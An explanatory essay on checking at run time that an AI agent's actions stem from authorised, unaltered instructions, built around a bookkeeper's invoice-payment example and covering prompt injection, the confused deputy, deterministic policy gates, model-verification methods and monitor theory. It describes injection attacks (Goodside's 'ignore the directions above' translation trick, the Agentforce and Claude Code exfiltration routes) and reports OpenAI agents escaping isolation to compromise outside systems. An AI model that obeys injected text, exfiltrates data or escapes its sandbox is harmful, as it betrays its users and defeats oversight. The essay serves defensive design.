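# Verifying at Run Time That an AI Agent Acts on Authorised, Unaltered Instructions

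## How an agent receives instructions and acts on them

An AI agent is a large language model connected to tools, which chooses actions step by step towards a goal. The tools may let it search a mailbox, edit files or move money, and it uses them with the permissions of the person or organisation it works for. It also reads a lot of text they did not write, such as emails, web pages and the output of other programs. Verifying an agent's instructions at run time means checking, before an action takes effect, that the action follows from an instruction given by someone entitled to give it, that it stays within what that person approved, and that nothing the agent read has altered the instruction. How much of this software can check depends on how instructions reach the model.

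In a hypothetical example, Dana, a bookkeeper at a small firm, types to her AI agent, "Pay Acme's October invoice. It's in my mailbox. Up to 2,000 euros." The agent has one tool for reading and sending email and another for making bank transfers. Acme's email asks for 1,900 euros and gives an account number.

### The agent loop

An agent works in a cycle, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Ordinary software around the model first assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions (commonly called the system message), descriptions of the available tools, and the user's request. The software converts this text into tokens, which are integers that index into the model's vocabulary, and the model generates more tokens in reply. The reply is either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request giving a tool's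 name and arguments. The software executes any tool call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message for the user with no further tool call, which may be after hundreds of calls.

In Dana's case, the sequence on the first pass holds the system message, the tool descriptions and her request. The model proposes a mailbox search, and the software runs it and appends Acme's email to the sequence. On the second pass, the model reads the extended sequence and proposes a transfer of 1,900 euros to the account in the email. Dana chose Acme as the payee, but the account number came from the email. The tool call contains only a tool name, a payee, an account number and an amount, so it doesn't record where each value came from.

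According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model emits a request that other code carries out, and "never runs anything on its own". A program can therefore refuse the request before it takes effect. For most tools, the application developer's code runs the operation and so controls whether to refuse it. For a few, including web search, Anthropic's servers run the operation, and the developer's application usually sees the call only afterwards.

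The token sequence includes some markers showing where its parts came from. OpenAI documents the format on which it trained its gpt-oss models. One reserved token opens each message, a header names the role, a second reserved token introduces the content and a third closes the message. A tool call ends with a different token, at which point the software stops generation and handles the call. When instructions conflict, the model is supposed to prioritise them by role, from highest to lowest: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. Acme's email would arrive under the tool role, which ranks lowest. But the role labels are themselves tokens, and the model may fail to follow their ranking. The format has no separate mechanism that removes a lower-ranked instruction.

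The role labels are also coarse. Anthropic's models receive the result of a tool call in a specially marked block inside a user message. Codex, as Bolin describes it, also gives the user role to text that the user did not type for the current request, including instructions gathered from several sources and a description of the working directory. When a conversation grows too long for the model, Codex replaces it with something shorter, which in an early version was a summary the model wrote. The model may then be working from a paraphrase of what Dana asked, so anyone who wants to compare the agent's actions with her instruction should keep a copy of it outside the prompt.

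Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, compress the loop into one line:

aₜ ~ f( · | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ )

Here f is the model, p is the user's prompt, Trₜ₋₁ is the record of actions and results so far, and Mₜ is any memory the agent keeps between sessions. The action aₜ is sampled from a distribution that depends on p, Trₜ₋₁ and Mₜ. Dana controls p, but anyone who can email her can add text to Tr and so shift the distribution without changing her instruction.

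### Who may authorise what

The harm such a shift can do depends on what the agent may do in Dana's name. A principal is a person, organisation or service on whose authority an agent acts. Dana is one, and so is her firm. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines the other terms, which people often use interchangeably. Authority is the full range of resources a principal may access and effects they may bring about; Dana's might cover any supplier payment below 50,000 euros. A permission is one entry in a policy, such as the right to submit transfers from one account. A grant delegates part of the principal's authority to an agent for a task, under stated conditions and within the organisation's rules. The extent of a grant is its scope. An approval is an explicit confirmation, from the user or a designated reviewer, that allows a sensitive operation or widens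 the grant. If Acme's invoice had been for 2,300 euros, the agent would have needed an approval to pay it.

An agent's tools can do more than the user has authorised. Dana's agent needs its mail tool to find the invoice, and the same tool can forward messages, but her request did not grant permission to forward them. Zhou and Zhang likewise note that access to a document need not include authority to transmit it. They also distinguish between informing a decision and authorising one. Dana sent the agent to the invoice for the amount and the account number, so it can rightly use those details, but the invoice cannot raise her limit, whatever its wording.

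Her grant, though, omits the account number and doesn't specify whether the 2,000 euro limit applies to each transfer or to the whole job. A human bookkeeper would fill in both details without noticing, but someone has to specify them before code can enforce the grant. That is hard to do in general, because an agent often discovers which resources and tools it needs only after the user has delegated the task.

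### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing text in material that a model will read, so that the model treats the text as an instruction. The name spread after *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) described an experiment by Riley Goodside. Goodside asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to translate a text from English to French. The text was an instruction to ignore the directions above it and give a taunt as the translation, and GPT-3 gave the taunt. Adding a warning about trick directions to the prompt did not prevent this.

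Willison compared prompt injection with SQL injection, in which a website inserts a visitor's input into a database command and the input contains a command of its own. Parameterised queries prevent this in databases by keeping the command and the data apart. Willison hoped for something similar in language models, but by April 2023 he thought it "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the architectures of the time. The reason, according to David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, is that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

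In direct injection, the attacker is the user. For example, a customer tells a company's service agent to ignore its previous instructions and explain the pricing algorithm, which the company told it to keep secret. In indirect injection, the attacker has no access to the system and leaves text where the system will read it. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it for interview. Dana faces indirect injection, since anyone who knows her address can write to her.

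Instructions from outside can be legitimate, as in an invoice or a recipe. Siu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to follow a recipe from a website. The instruction "bake at 350°F" comes from an unauthenticated source, but the agent should still obey it. They therefore count a case as indirect injection only if the agent followed an instruction from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the user's objective. This seems better than a rule based only on where the text came from, but much depends on the second condition, which requires somebody to judge what serves Dana's objective.

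### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew a version of this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. The compiler wrote usage statistics to a file there, so staff gave it a licence to write to files in SYSX. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. Because the compiler's licence covered that file, the operating system let the debugging output overwrite the billing records.

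The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the compiler got its licence. Hardy argues that the compiler ran on authority from two sources, its invoker and its own licence, and had no way to specify which it was using for a given write. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy prefers a capability, which is a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of a name, and a user with no right to write to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

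Dana's agent is a deputy of this sort. It holds her mail and banking permissions, and a stranger who has neither can try to steer it. Siu and colleagues reserve the term for a narrower case, closer to Hardy's, in which an authenticated user gets the agent to fetch something she is not allowed to see, such as her colleagues' salaries. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) notes that tools make the consequences more serious, because the agent can take incorrect actions rather than only produce incorrect text. Permissions that are broader or last longer than the task requires increase the potential harm further.

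Capabilities would help Dana up to a point. An agent that can read mail but not send it cannot forward her mailbox. However, her case only partly matches Hardy's. According to *Silent Egress* (2026), the classical deputy is confused about which principal it is serving, whereas an agent is confused about what its principal meant, because it cannot reliably tell her request from instructions in the content it fetched. Running the agent on Dana's authority alone, correctly labelled, does not resolve that confusion.

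David C concludes that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy", and that designers should focus on safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do. He relays a simple rule that when a model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to that party's. Applied strictly, this rule would stop Dana's agent from paying anyone once it had opened the email, because Acme has no right to move her firm's money.

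### Origin, scope and integrity

Dana needs three properties to hold before the payment is made. Origin holds if a principal with the necessary authority gave the instruction. Scope holds if the action, counted together with the agent's earlier actions under the same grant, stays within what that principal granted. Integrity holds if the principal's instruction determines the action and unauthorised content has not altered it. Her payment can fail in at least four ways, and checking only one property would not detect them all.

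| Failure | Origin | Scope | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The email contains an order to forward Dana's mailbox to an outside address, and the agent obeys | broken | broken | broken |
| B. An attacker has replaced only the account number in the email, and the agent pays 1,900 euros into the attacker's account | holds | holds, unless the grant fixes the account | broken |
| C. Somebody else is using Dana's session and types the request | broken | holds | holds |
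| D. The agent makes two payments of 1,900 euros | holds | broken | holds |

A is a textbook injection. It breaks all three properties, since the order to forward came from whoever wrote the email, who has no authority over Dana's mailbox. It is also in one respect the easiest to stop, because a check on scope alone catches it without tracing where the order came from.

C involves no injection. The agent does what the request asks within the limit it states, but scope and integrity hold only in that sense, because the intruder had no authority to grant anything. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists a similar threat, in which an attacker steals a bearer credential, which works for whoever presents it, and replays it from another context. C would also pass under the definitions of Siu and colleagues, which depend on whether an instruction came from a currently authenticated user, because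 the intruder is using a session that counts as Dana's. Better evidence of origin has to come from outside the session, for instance from a delegation that Dana signs with a key the intruder does not have.

D can happen without an attacker, for example if the bank's acknowledgement is lost and the agent tries again. Each transfer is below 2,000 euros, but together they come to 3,800, so a check applied to each call separately passes both. Zhou and Zhang cite such retries, made without knowing whether the first attempt succeeded, as one reason that checking the initiating call is not enough.

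B is the hard case because the altered email only needs to give a false account number where the agent was right to look for one, and doesn't need to contain any order to the agent. A careful human clerk could fall for it. If the grant had fixed Acme's account in advance, B would be an ordinary breach of scope, but Dana left the agent to take the number from the invoice.

Siu and colleagues discuss a very similar case. A user orders ingredients for dinner, the recipe page contains an instruction to use the payment method ending in 9876, and the agent complies. They call this a security violation, although they also say the purchase serves the user's objective. Their formal definition does not support this verdict, because its source condition allows an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever the resulting action serves the objective. One way to reconcile the two is to define the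 objective more precisely, so that paying by a method the user did not choose counts as failing to serve it. For Dana, the question is then whether this particular transfer pays Acme. Her request and the email do not contain enough information to answer that, but someone who knows Acme's real account number could.

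## What "deterministic" can mean for an AI agent

People who build agent safeguards often call them deterministic, which can mean three different things. First, the check on a proposed action may be deterministic, which means that ordinary code evaluates a condition on the request, the current state and the policy, and gives the same verdict whenever those inputs are the same. Second, the model's run may be reproducible, so that the same input yields the same tokens. Third, someone may be able to show which model and configuration produced the tokens. Each of these can be true while the other two are false, and only the check can stop a transfer before it leaves Dana's account.

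### A check that always gives the same verdict

Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes a gate that sits between an agent and its tools. The gate first rewrites each proposed action in a canonical form, with fixed field names, a fixed order and defaults filled in. A request to "deploy" the payments service to "prod" and a request to "release" it to "production" then come out identical. The gate computes a hash of the result, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the action changes, and evaluates

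d = Eval(A, P, S)

Here A is the canonical action, P is the set of policies, S is the relevant state (such as money already spent), and d is permit, defer or deny. If d is permit, the gate issues a signed permission bound to the hash, and the tool refuses any call without one. If d is defer, the action waits, perhaps for a person's approval. The approval becomes part of S and the gate evaluates the action again, so approval alone does not release the action. If the gate crashes, times out or finds no policy, the action does not run.

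The state S lets such a gate catch failure D, the double payment. After the first transfer, S records 1,900 euros spent, so a rule on the running total denies the second. The check is still deterministic even though identical requests get different verdicts, because S changed between them. Faramesh also treats each hash as single-use unless a policy allows repeats. In one of Fatmi's tests, 64 workers submitted a million copies of one request, and the request never executed twice. But a single-use rule could also block a legitimate payment. If November's invoice is also for 1,900 euros, its payment has the same hash as the first unless the canonical form includes something like an invoice number.

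The checks are fast. In the developer's own tests, on one desktop-class machine with synthetic requests, Fatmi reports a median decision time of 2.2 milliseconds and a 95th percentile of 9.6 milliseconds. Fatmi also reports coverage of 0.9993 in normal operation, where any value below 1 means some actions executed without a valid permission, but says none of the listed bypass attempts succeeded. Fatmi attributes this to deliberate fault injection, which does not quite reconcile the two results.

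Fatmi also claims that authorisation cannot be deterministic without a canonical form, though strictly a function of the raw text would be deterministic too. The canonical form adds consistency: two wordings of one action get the same verdict, provided somebody has listed the equivalences correctly. That is very hard to do for free text. An article from the technical publisher O'Reilly points out that if an agent emits a sentence asking for an invoice to be approved, only another language model can parse it, which brings back the indeterminacy. The article concludes that any consequential action should reach the gate as a typed tool call.

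A deterministic check with a wrong rule makes the same mistake every time. O'Reilly recounts an attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform, that researchers at the security firm Noma disclosed in September 2025. The researchers put instructions in the description field of a web form, and when an employee later asked the agent to process the entry, it sent customer data to an outside server. The server's domain was on Salesforce's list of trusted destinations, but its registration had expired and the researchers had bought it for about five dollars. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a similar gap in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asked for human approval before many shell commands but not before `ping`. Injected text could therefore make the agent read a secret key and ping an address containing it, and the lookup of that address carried the key to the attacker's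 server.

Fatmi acknowledges this limit, writing that the framework "does not address intent correctness, semantic interpretation, or cognition". An instruction that was ambiguous before canonicalisation stays ambiguous afterwards. In failure B, where an attacker has replaced the account number in Acme's email, a gate that has only Dana's request to check against permits the payment, because it is to Acme and for less than 2,000 euros. The gate then writes a tamper-evident record that the policy allowed it. O'Reilly's sample policy comes closer to what Dana needs, because it checks vendors against an approved registry instead of trusting the email. If the registry held Acme's account number, the gate would stop B. But this protection would depend on the registry being correct. If its number were outdated, the gate would refuse the correct payment just as reliably.

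### Reproducing the model's run

Faramesh offers what Fatmi calls deterministic replay, which re-evaluates a recorded action under the old policy or a new one. No model runs during replay, so it can show why the gate permitted a transfer but not why the agent proposed it. Explaining the proposal requires running the model again and getting the same tokens, which is difficult.

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Above zero, the software draws a token at random, favouring those with higher scores, and fixing the seed of the random number generator makes the draw repeatable. At zero, it always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should give the same reply.

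In practice, a model that always picks the highest-scoring token often still gives different outputs for the same input, because the scores vary slightly between runs. Computers round floating-point numbers after each operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The differences inside a model are usually tiny, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, they can change which one the model picks. Every later token then depends on that changed text.

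Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, identifies batching as the main reason a language model's computation can give different results for the same request. A server processes several users' requests together, and its low-level routines divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes. Dana's request shares its batch with strangers' requests, and how many there are depends on how busy the server is. The paper rejects the common explanation that results vary because parallel threads on a graphics processor finish, and so add numbers, in an unpredictable order. The operations a language model uses to produce text give bit-for-bit equal results when repeated on the same inputs.

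The lab tested this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different completions, the most common of which occurred 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The lab then replaced the routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 completions were identical.

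The fix slows the server down. On a smaller model, the lab's server needed 26 seconds for 1,000 short replies in its normal mode, 55 seconds with the first version of the new routines and 42 after an improvement to one of them. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), developers of the serving software SGLang later reduced the overhead to about 34%. *CoRun* (2026) reports losses of up to 74% of serving throughput. These numbers come from different set-ups, so they don't show a trend. Newer designs try to avoid the full slowdown. *BlockLock* (2026), for instance, protects only the requests that need to be reproducible.

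Even a fixed model is reproducible only on the same hardware and software versions. *Vosti* (2026) emphasises that the rest of the server matters too, since a scheduler or cache that gives the routines different inputs will make their results inconsistent. Reproducible inference makes an agent's next action a fixed function of the prompt, the record of earlier steps and any stored memory, so reproducing that action also requires preserving all three. If the agent searches Dana's mailbox again during a replay a week later, it may find different emails and act differently.

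With a complete record of failure A, the forwarded mailbox, an investigator could rerun the agent without the attacker's email to see whether the forwarding depended on it, with no random variation to confuse the comparison. But a replay that includes the email reproduces the hijacking token for token. Reproducibility also doesn't make an attack less likely to work. For a given context and seed, an injection that would otherwise succeed in one run out of twenty either always succeeds or never does.

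### Showing which model ran

Dana's firm might choose a model because it resisted injection well in tests, and would then want to know that its provider serves that model. A provider can save money by substituting a smaller model or by quantizing the advertised one, which means storing its numbers at lower precision. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites evaluations of companies serving the open model Kimi K2, in which some companies' versions reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference version on coarse statistics of tool-calling behaviour.

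If the verifier has the same weights, hardware and software, and the run is reproducible, it can simply run the model again and compare. *DiFR* deals with the more usual case where the hardware or software differs. Most serving software samples by adding random noise g to each token's logit ℓ, multiplied by the temperature T, and taking the token with the highest total. A provider and a verifier who share a seed draw the same noise. The verifier feeds the provider's text through its own trusted copy of the model and computes, at each position,

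δ = (ℓ[t̂] + T·g[t̂]) − (ℓ[t\*] + T·g[t\*])

where t\* is the provider's token and t̂ is the one the verifier would have picked. If they agree, δ is zero, and if rounding tipped a near tie, δ is small. A persistent excess suggests that the provider ran something else.

Over 98% of tokens matched exactly in the experiments. Using 300 tokens, the method detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999, where AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad sample scores worse than a randomly chosen honest one. Small changes can be harder to detect. For one of the two models Karvonen and colleagues plot, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 was difficult to distinguish from honest runs when those runs came from two types of graphics processor. The method adds no overhead for the provider, and the verifier runs one pass over the text, which takes less compute than generating it.

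Alternatively, the provider can send compressed fingerprints of the model's internal activations. *DiFR* detects 4-bit quantization from such fingerprints using two tokens. However, the fingerprints show only that the model would produce these activations when given this text. A dishonest provider could write a transfer order by hand, run it through the genuine model and send correct fingerprints.

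Re-execution also assumes that the verifier has the weights, the full prompt and the seed. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that a customer of a closed model never has these. Hardware attestation is one alternative. A processor with a protected area, or enclave, measures the software it loads and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, so the customer can check the signature without seeing the weights. *IMMACULATE* (2026) combines attestation with re-execution by running a full-precision reference copy of the model inside an Intel enclave and using it to check the production system for substitution and quantization. Song objects that attestation shifts the customer's trust to the chip vendor's keys and firmware, and depends on nothing leaking through side channels. It also requires particular processors, which excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

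The customer must also know what the measurement should be. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines the gap between the weights a publisher signs and the quantized file people run. It recommends quantizing the signed original again and comparing the result in full with the file people run, or using attestation where that isn't possible. Checking a random sample is weak against small changes. If a verifier checks k of N blocks and an attacker has altered m, the chance of detection is at most km/N. With one altered block in a million and a thousand checks, that limit is 0.1%.

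Cryptographic proofs avoid the need to trust the hardware, but they take a lot of computation. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 803 seconds to prove each pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, or around 18 days for a 2,000-token reply. Later systems are much faster, largely because some of them prove only a random sample of the computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) uses sampling on a 70-billion-parameter model, but in the configuration it measured, the sample would include a single faulty component only 1.86% of the time. Song, an independent researcher, reports in a preprint 450 seconds of GPU time for a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The guarantee is deliberately loose. At the default setting, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the tokens raises the number of samples from 315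 to 2,073 and the proving computation about 6.6 times.

The tolerance makes sense for catching a provider who saves money by running a cheaper model, but it is a poor fit for Dana, who could lose 1,900 euros to a change in the few tokens that spell an account number. Song says the system doesn't protect against small tampering with output tokens or establish that what external tools return is true. All four of Dana's failures can also occur with exactly the advertised model, correctly configured, so even perfect evidence of what ran would not reveal them. Attestation may do more good when applied to the gate, which is far smaller than the model. A bank could then ask for signed evidence that the expected checking code, with the expected policy, had approved the transfer.

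### An unreliable proposer behind a reliable checker

The argument for relying so heavily on the gate comes from an old idea in fault-tolerant computing. Engineers call a component fail-stop if it halts when it fails instead of continuing with wrong outputs. A language model isn't fail-stop, since a hijacked model produces tool calls as fluently as one that hasn't been hijacked. But if a reliable checker blocks every call that breaks the rules, the model and checker together behave a little like a fail-stop component, because errors the checker can recognise lead to no action.

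*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), whose authors work at Google, NVIDIA and several universities among other places, argues for this design. It compares the model to a program running under an operating system, which assumes that any program may be hostile and still keeps it away from other programs' files. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, state the benefit as a theorem. If the gate is correct, deterministic and not a language model, and every action passes through it, then no sequence of model outputs can cause an action that the gate denies. This is close to true by definition, but it does bring out what the gate has over a filter that works most of the time. Suppose a filter misses each malicious attempt with probability q, independently. Over n attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

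1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

which for q = 1% and n = 100 is about 63%. Trying again gains nothing against a deterministic gate unless the request or the state changes.

The analogy is limited because a fail-stop component halts whenever it fails, whereas the gate halts only when a rule is broken, so it doesn't halt in failure B. Classical faults also tend to be random, while an attacker who knows the rules can choose an attack they permit, as the researchers did when they bought the expired domain. Stopping can also cause problems, though in Dana's case it may only mean that Acme is paid late.

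The checker can also be attacked. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as a potential attacker of the trusted components around it, and cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal evaluations, escaped their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at Hugging Face. A fixed rule does not help if the agent can gain access to the machine that applies it, or reach the tool without passing through the gate. Which properties a monitor can enforce and whether it sees every action are separate questions.

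### Whether the checker may be another model

O'Reilly's article says the check must be "deterministic code, not another model". A second model that judges whether a proposed action looks dangerous can be manipulated as the first was, so adding one doesn't remove the vulnerability. Bhattarai and Vu argue more formally that if a system decides which text is a command purely from the text's content, some attacker-written content will have a non-zero probability of making it mistake data for a command. They argue that this applies equally to a "guardian" model that reads the same stream.

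The conclusion that such a guardian offers no guarantee is hard to dispute, but the theorem does not establish how often the guardian would fail. A model that samples its outputs gives almost every output some probability, so proving that failure has a non-zero probability establishes little, and Bhattarai and Vu accept that learned filters can reduce the rate of successful attacks. Their argument also assumes that the guardian reads the attacker's text. An attacker would have much less influence over a second model that saw only Dana's request and the proposed tool call, although they could still put a few words in a payee name or payment reference.

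The spending limit is protected because its verdict depends on a number and a running total, and no wording in Acme's email can alter how the gate compares them. Determinism doesn't really separate the two kinds of checker. A model running at temperature zero on reproducible software would give the same verdict on the same request every time, but an attacker could still fool it. A keyword filter is deterministic code, yet an attacker can reword a message to get past it. Faramesh's definition would even admit a rule that denies any action that a classifier has scored as high-risk, provided the score is part of the recorded state.

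The main argument for still using models is that some questions have no such rule. O'Reilly's article accepts this for judgements like whether an email is phishing. It still uses a model for these, and limits the damage by making actions reversible and sending the larger ones to a person. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also accepts that a more robust model reduces the burden on other defences, as long as security does not depend on the model alone. A person or a model also has to turn Dana's ordinary English into rules, and the same paper lists doing this reliably as an open research problem.

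So a flat ban on models seems too strong, and much depends on what the second model is allowed to decide. If it can only block or defer actions that the fixed rules already permit, Dana still has the protection of those rules when an attacker fools it. But if it can also approve actions that the rules would refuse, an attacker who fools it can get those actions through. A model with only a veto will still sometimes hold up legitimate payments, and an attacker might provoke it into doing so.

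In failure B, a model with a veto might detect that the altered email reads differently from Acme's earlier ones and defer the payment until Dana has looked at it. A careful forger could avoid that by changing only the account number. A better test would be to compare that number with the one on Acme's last paid invoice, which ordinary code can do.

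## What a runtime monitor can enforce, and whether it sees every action

A gate such as Faramesh's is a runtime monitor, software outside the model that checks each proposed action and can block it. It can easily compare the account number in Dana's transfer with the one on Acme's last paid invoice. But she might also want some things that no such monitor can enforce, however well someone writes its rules. Even the rules a monitor can enforce protect her only from actions that pass through it.

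### Policies a halting monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps and can only halt the program when the next step would break a policy. Firewalls and the access checks in operating systems work this way. A run is the sequence of steps a program takes on one occasion, and a policy is a condition on the whole set of runs the program could produce. A halting monitor can enforce a policy only if three conditions hold:

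1. The policy judges each run on its own, because the monitor sees only the run in progress.
2. Once a partial run breaks the policy, no continuation can repair it. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a bad partial run pass in the hope that later steps will make it good.
3. Every run that breaks the policy does so after finitely many steps, because the monitor has to act at some definite point.

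Computer scientists call policies that meet these conditions safety properties. Informally, they require that nothing forbidden ever happens. In symbols, a set Γ of acceptable runs is a safety property if every run σ outside it has a finite beginning σ[..i] that no continuation τ can bring back into Γ:

σ ∉ Γ ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ

Dana's spending limit is a safety property, since once the agent has paid out 2,001 euros, no later step changes the fact that it went over. "No payment without a prior approval" is another. Schneider specifies such policies as security automata, which are machines with a set of states and a list of permitted moves between them. The monitor runs the automaton alongside the program and halts the program if the current state has no move for the next step. Here, two states are enough:

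```
                approve
 [ waiting ] -------------> [ approved ]
 [         ] <------------- [          ]
                  pay
```

The automaton starts in "waiting". An approval moves it to "approved" and a payment moves it back, so each approval covers one payment. Every other step leaves the state unchanged. "Waiting" has no arrow for a payment, so the monitor halts an agent that tries to pay in that state. If Dana had approved one payment to Acme, the automaton would be back in "waiting" when the agent attempted the second transfer in failure D, and the monitor would halt the agent.

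A usable version would also have to store which payee, account and amount Dana approved, or her approval would release any transfer. Schneider allows for this by keeping the state in variables. A rule against sending messages works only if the definition of "send" used in the arrow labels includes every way of sending one, and Schneider warns that some of these may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

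"Acme eventually gets paid" is not a safety property. An agent that hasn't paid by Tuesday might still pay on Wednesday, so no partial run breaks the policy and the monitor never halts the agent. Halting it wouldn't produce a payment either. In Schneider's example, a monitor can stop a seller from doing anything except serve a customer who has paid, but the seller can still stop without serving them. Adding a deadline of 31 October makes Dana's policy a safety property, because if Acme hasn't been paid by 1 November, the breach can't be undone. A monitor still can't enforce the policy, because the deadline will pass even if the agent is halted.

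### Monitors that can alter actions

A monitor can enforce more policies if it can change the sequence of actions as well as stop it. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) study monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. Such a monitor can hold back a series of actions while the program continues as though they had taken effect, then release them all once the series proves valid.

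Suppose Dana's firm requires an entry in its accounts after every payment. A payment without an entry breaks the rule, but adding the entry later fixes the violation, so the rule isn't a safety property. A halting monitor would have to block every payment or risk letting one through with no entry. A monitor that can edit the sequence of actions holds the payment until the agent writes the entry, then lets both through. Ligatti and colleagues prove that such monitors can enforce any "renewal" property, in which an endless run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are valid. The proof requires that code can decide whether a finite run is valid and that doing nothing counts as valid.

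The method fails when an action has to reach the outside world before the program can continue. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that sends an email and needs a reply, so the monitor cannot hold the email back and later cancel it. Dana's transfer would have the same problem if the accounts entry needed a confirmation number from the bank. These monitors still examine only one run at a time, which matters a great deal for integrity.

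### Why noninterference escapes a monitor

Integrity can naturally be defined as noninterference, the property that changing untrusted inputs cannot change protected outputs. In Dana's case, the untrusted input is the email and the protected output is the transfer. Suppose we run two agents twice each, changing only the account number in the email between runs. One agent copies the number from the email, and the other looks it up in the firm's registry of suppliers.

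| Account number in the email | Copying agent pays | Registry agent pays |
|---|---|---|
| Acme's | Acme's account | Acme's account |
| The attacker's | the attacker's account | Acme's account |

The copying agent violates noninterference because its transfer changes with the email, unlike the registry agent's. If a monitor sees only a single run, in which the email gives Acme's number and the money goes to Acme, it has to treat both agents alike because either could have produced that run. The copying agent's other run, in which the email gives the attacker's number and the money goes to the attacker, looks more suspicious. But an agent whose registry wrongly held the attacker's number would produce it too. That agent would harm Dana but still satisfy noninterference, because it would pay the attacker whatever the email contained.

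So each run of the copying agent could also have come from an agent that satisfies the policy, and the violation shows only when the two runs are compared. Schneider points out that, in general, whether information flows from one variable to another in a given run depends partly on what happens in other possible runs. A mechanism that ran the agent a second time with a different email would have information that a monitor lacks, but Schneider leaves open how much power that information adds.

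In practice, monitors avoid the problem by enforcing a stricter policy that implies noninterference. "No transfer after the agent has opened an outside email" is a safety property, and it prevents the email from influencing a transfer. It also prevents Dana from paying any invoice that arrives by email. Rules that label data by source and track those labels can be less restrictive, but they may also block harmless runs. Dana does not want full noninterference anyway, because the invoice is supposed to determine the amount.

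### Complete mediation

Security engineers call a monitor that guards access to protected resources a reference monitor. Since the 1970s, they have required that every protected action pass through it (complete mediation), that the program it watches be unable to tamper with it, and that it be small enough for people to verify. Schneider's automata depend on complete mediation and on the program being unable to write to the automaton's state. The size requirement is the main reason to keep the model out of the monitor, because people can review a short program line by line but not a large language model.

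*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that the tool call is the natural place to apply complete mediation, because the principal, the permission and the proposed action are all present there. But its review of 89 sources identifies run-time enforcement and limits on the combined effect of a series of calls as the two main unresolved gaps. The number of tools is part of the difficulty. The paper cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools.

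A single call can also contain many actions. If Dana's agent has a tool for running scripts, the monitor sees one call whose argument is a program. That program might send ten emails and make a transfer, possibly depending on a web page it hasn't fetched yet. Reading the script in advance won't reliably show what it will do, so the monitor has to check actions where they take effect, for instance at the connection to the bank. Alternatively, the developer can replace the script tool with a fixed list of typed operations.

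An agent can often reach the same resource through several interfaces. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent with permission to give someone read access to one code repository. A check guards the dialog box for granting access, but a command-line tool reaches the same stored settings through a handler that nobody registered with the check. Dana's agent might similarly have a guarded transfer tool and a browser already logged in to the bank's website. Hiding a tool from the agent isn't enough either. Zhu and Wang cite work showing that scripted clients can still call tools that a filter only leaves off the list.

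Even when the monitor checks an action, the facts it relied on may change before the action takes effect. If somebody edits Acme's registry entry after the gate permits a payment, and the transfer code looks the account up again, the money goes to an account the gate never checked. Similarly, if two transfers of 1,900 euros reach the gate at the same moment, each check finds the whole 2,000 euros unspent, and the gate permits both.

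The OpenAI agents' intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much can happen over channels that no check covers.

### Giving one component all the credentials

*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) relies on credentials for complete mediation. The model proposes actions, a gateway permits or denies them, and a separate component called the effector carries out the permitted ones. Only the effector holds credentials that can change anything. Before each change, it must send a record to a recorder and wait for a signed acknowledgement. If these rules hold and the recorder's signing key is safe, every change within the declared boundary is recorded before it happens. Rhodes and Kang call this trace completeness. In Dana's case, no script the agent wrote could log in to the bank, because only the effector would have the credentials.

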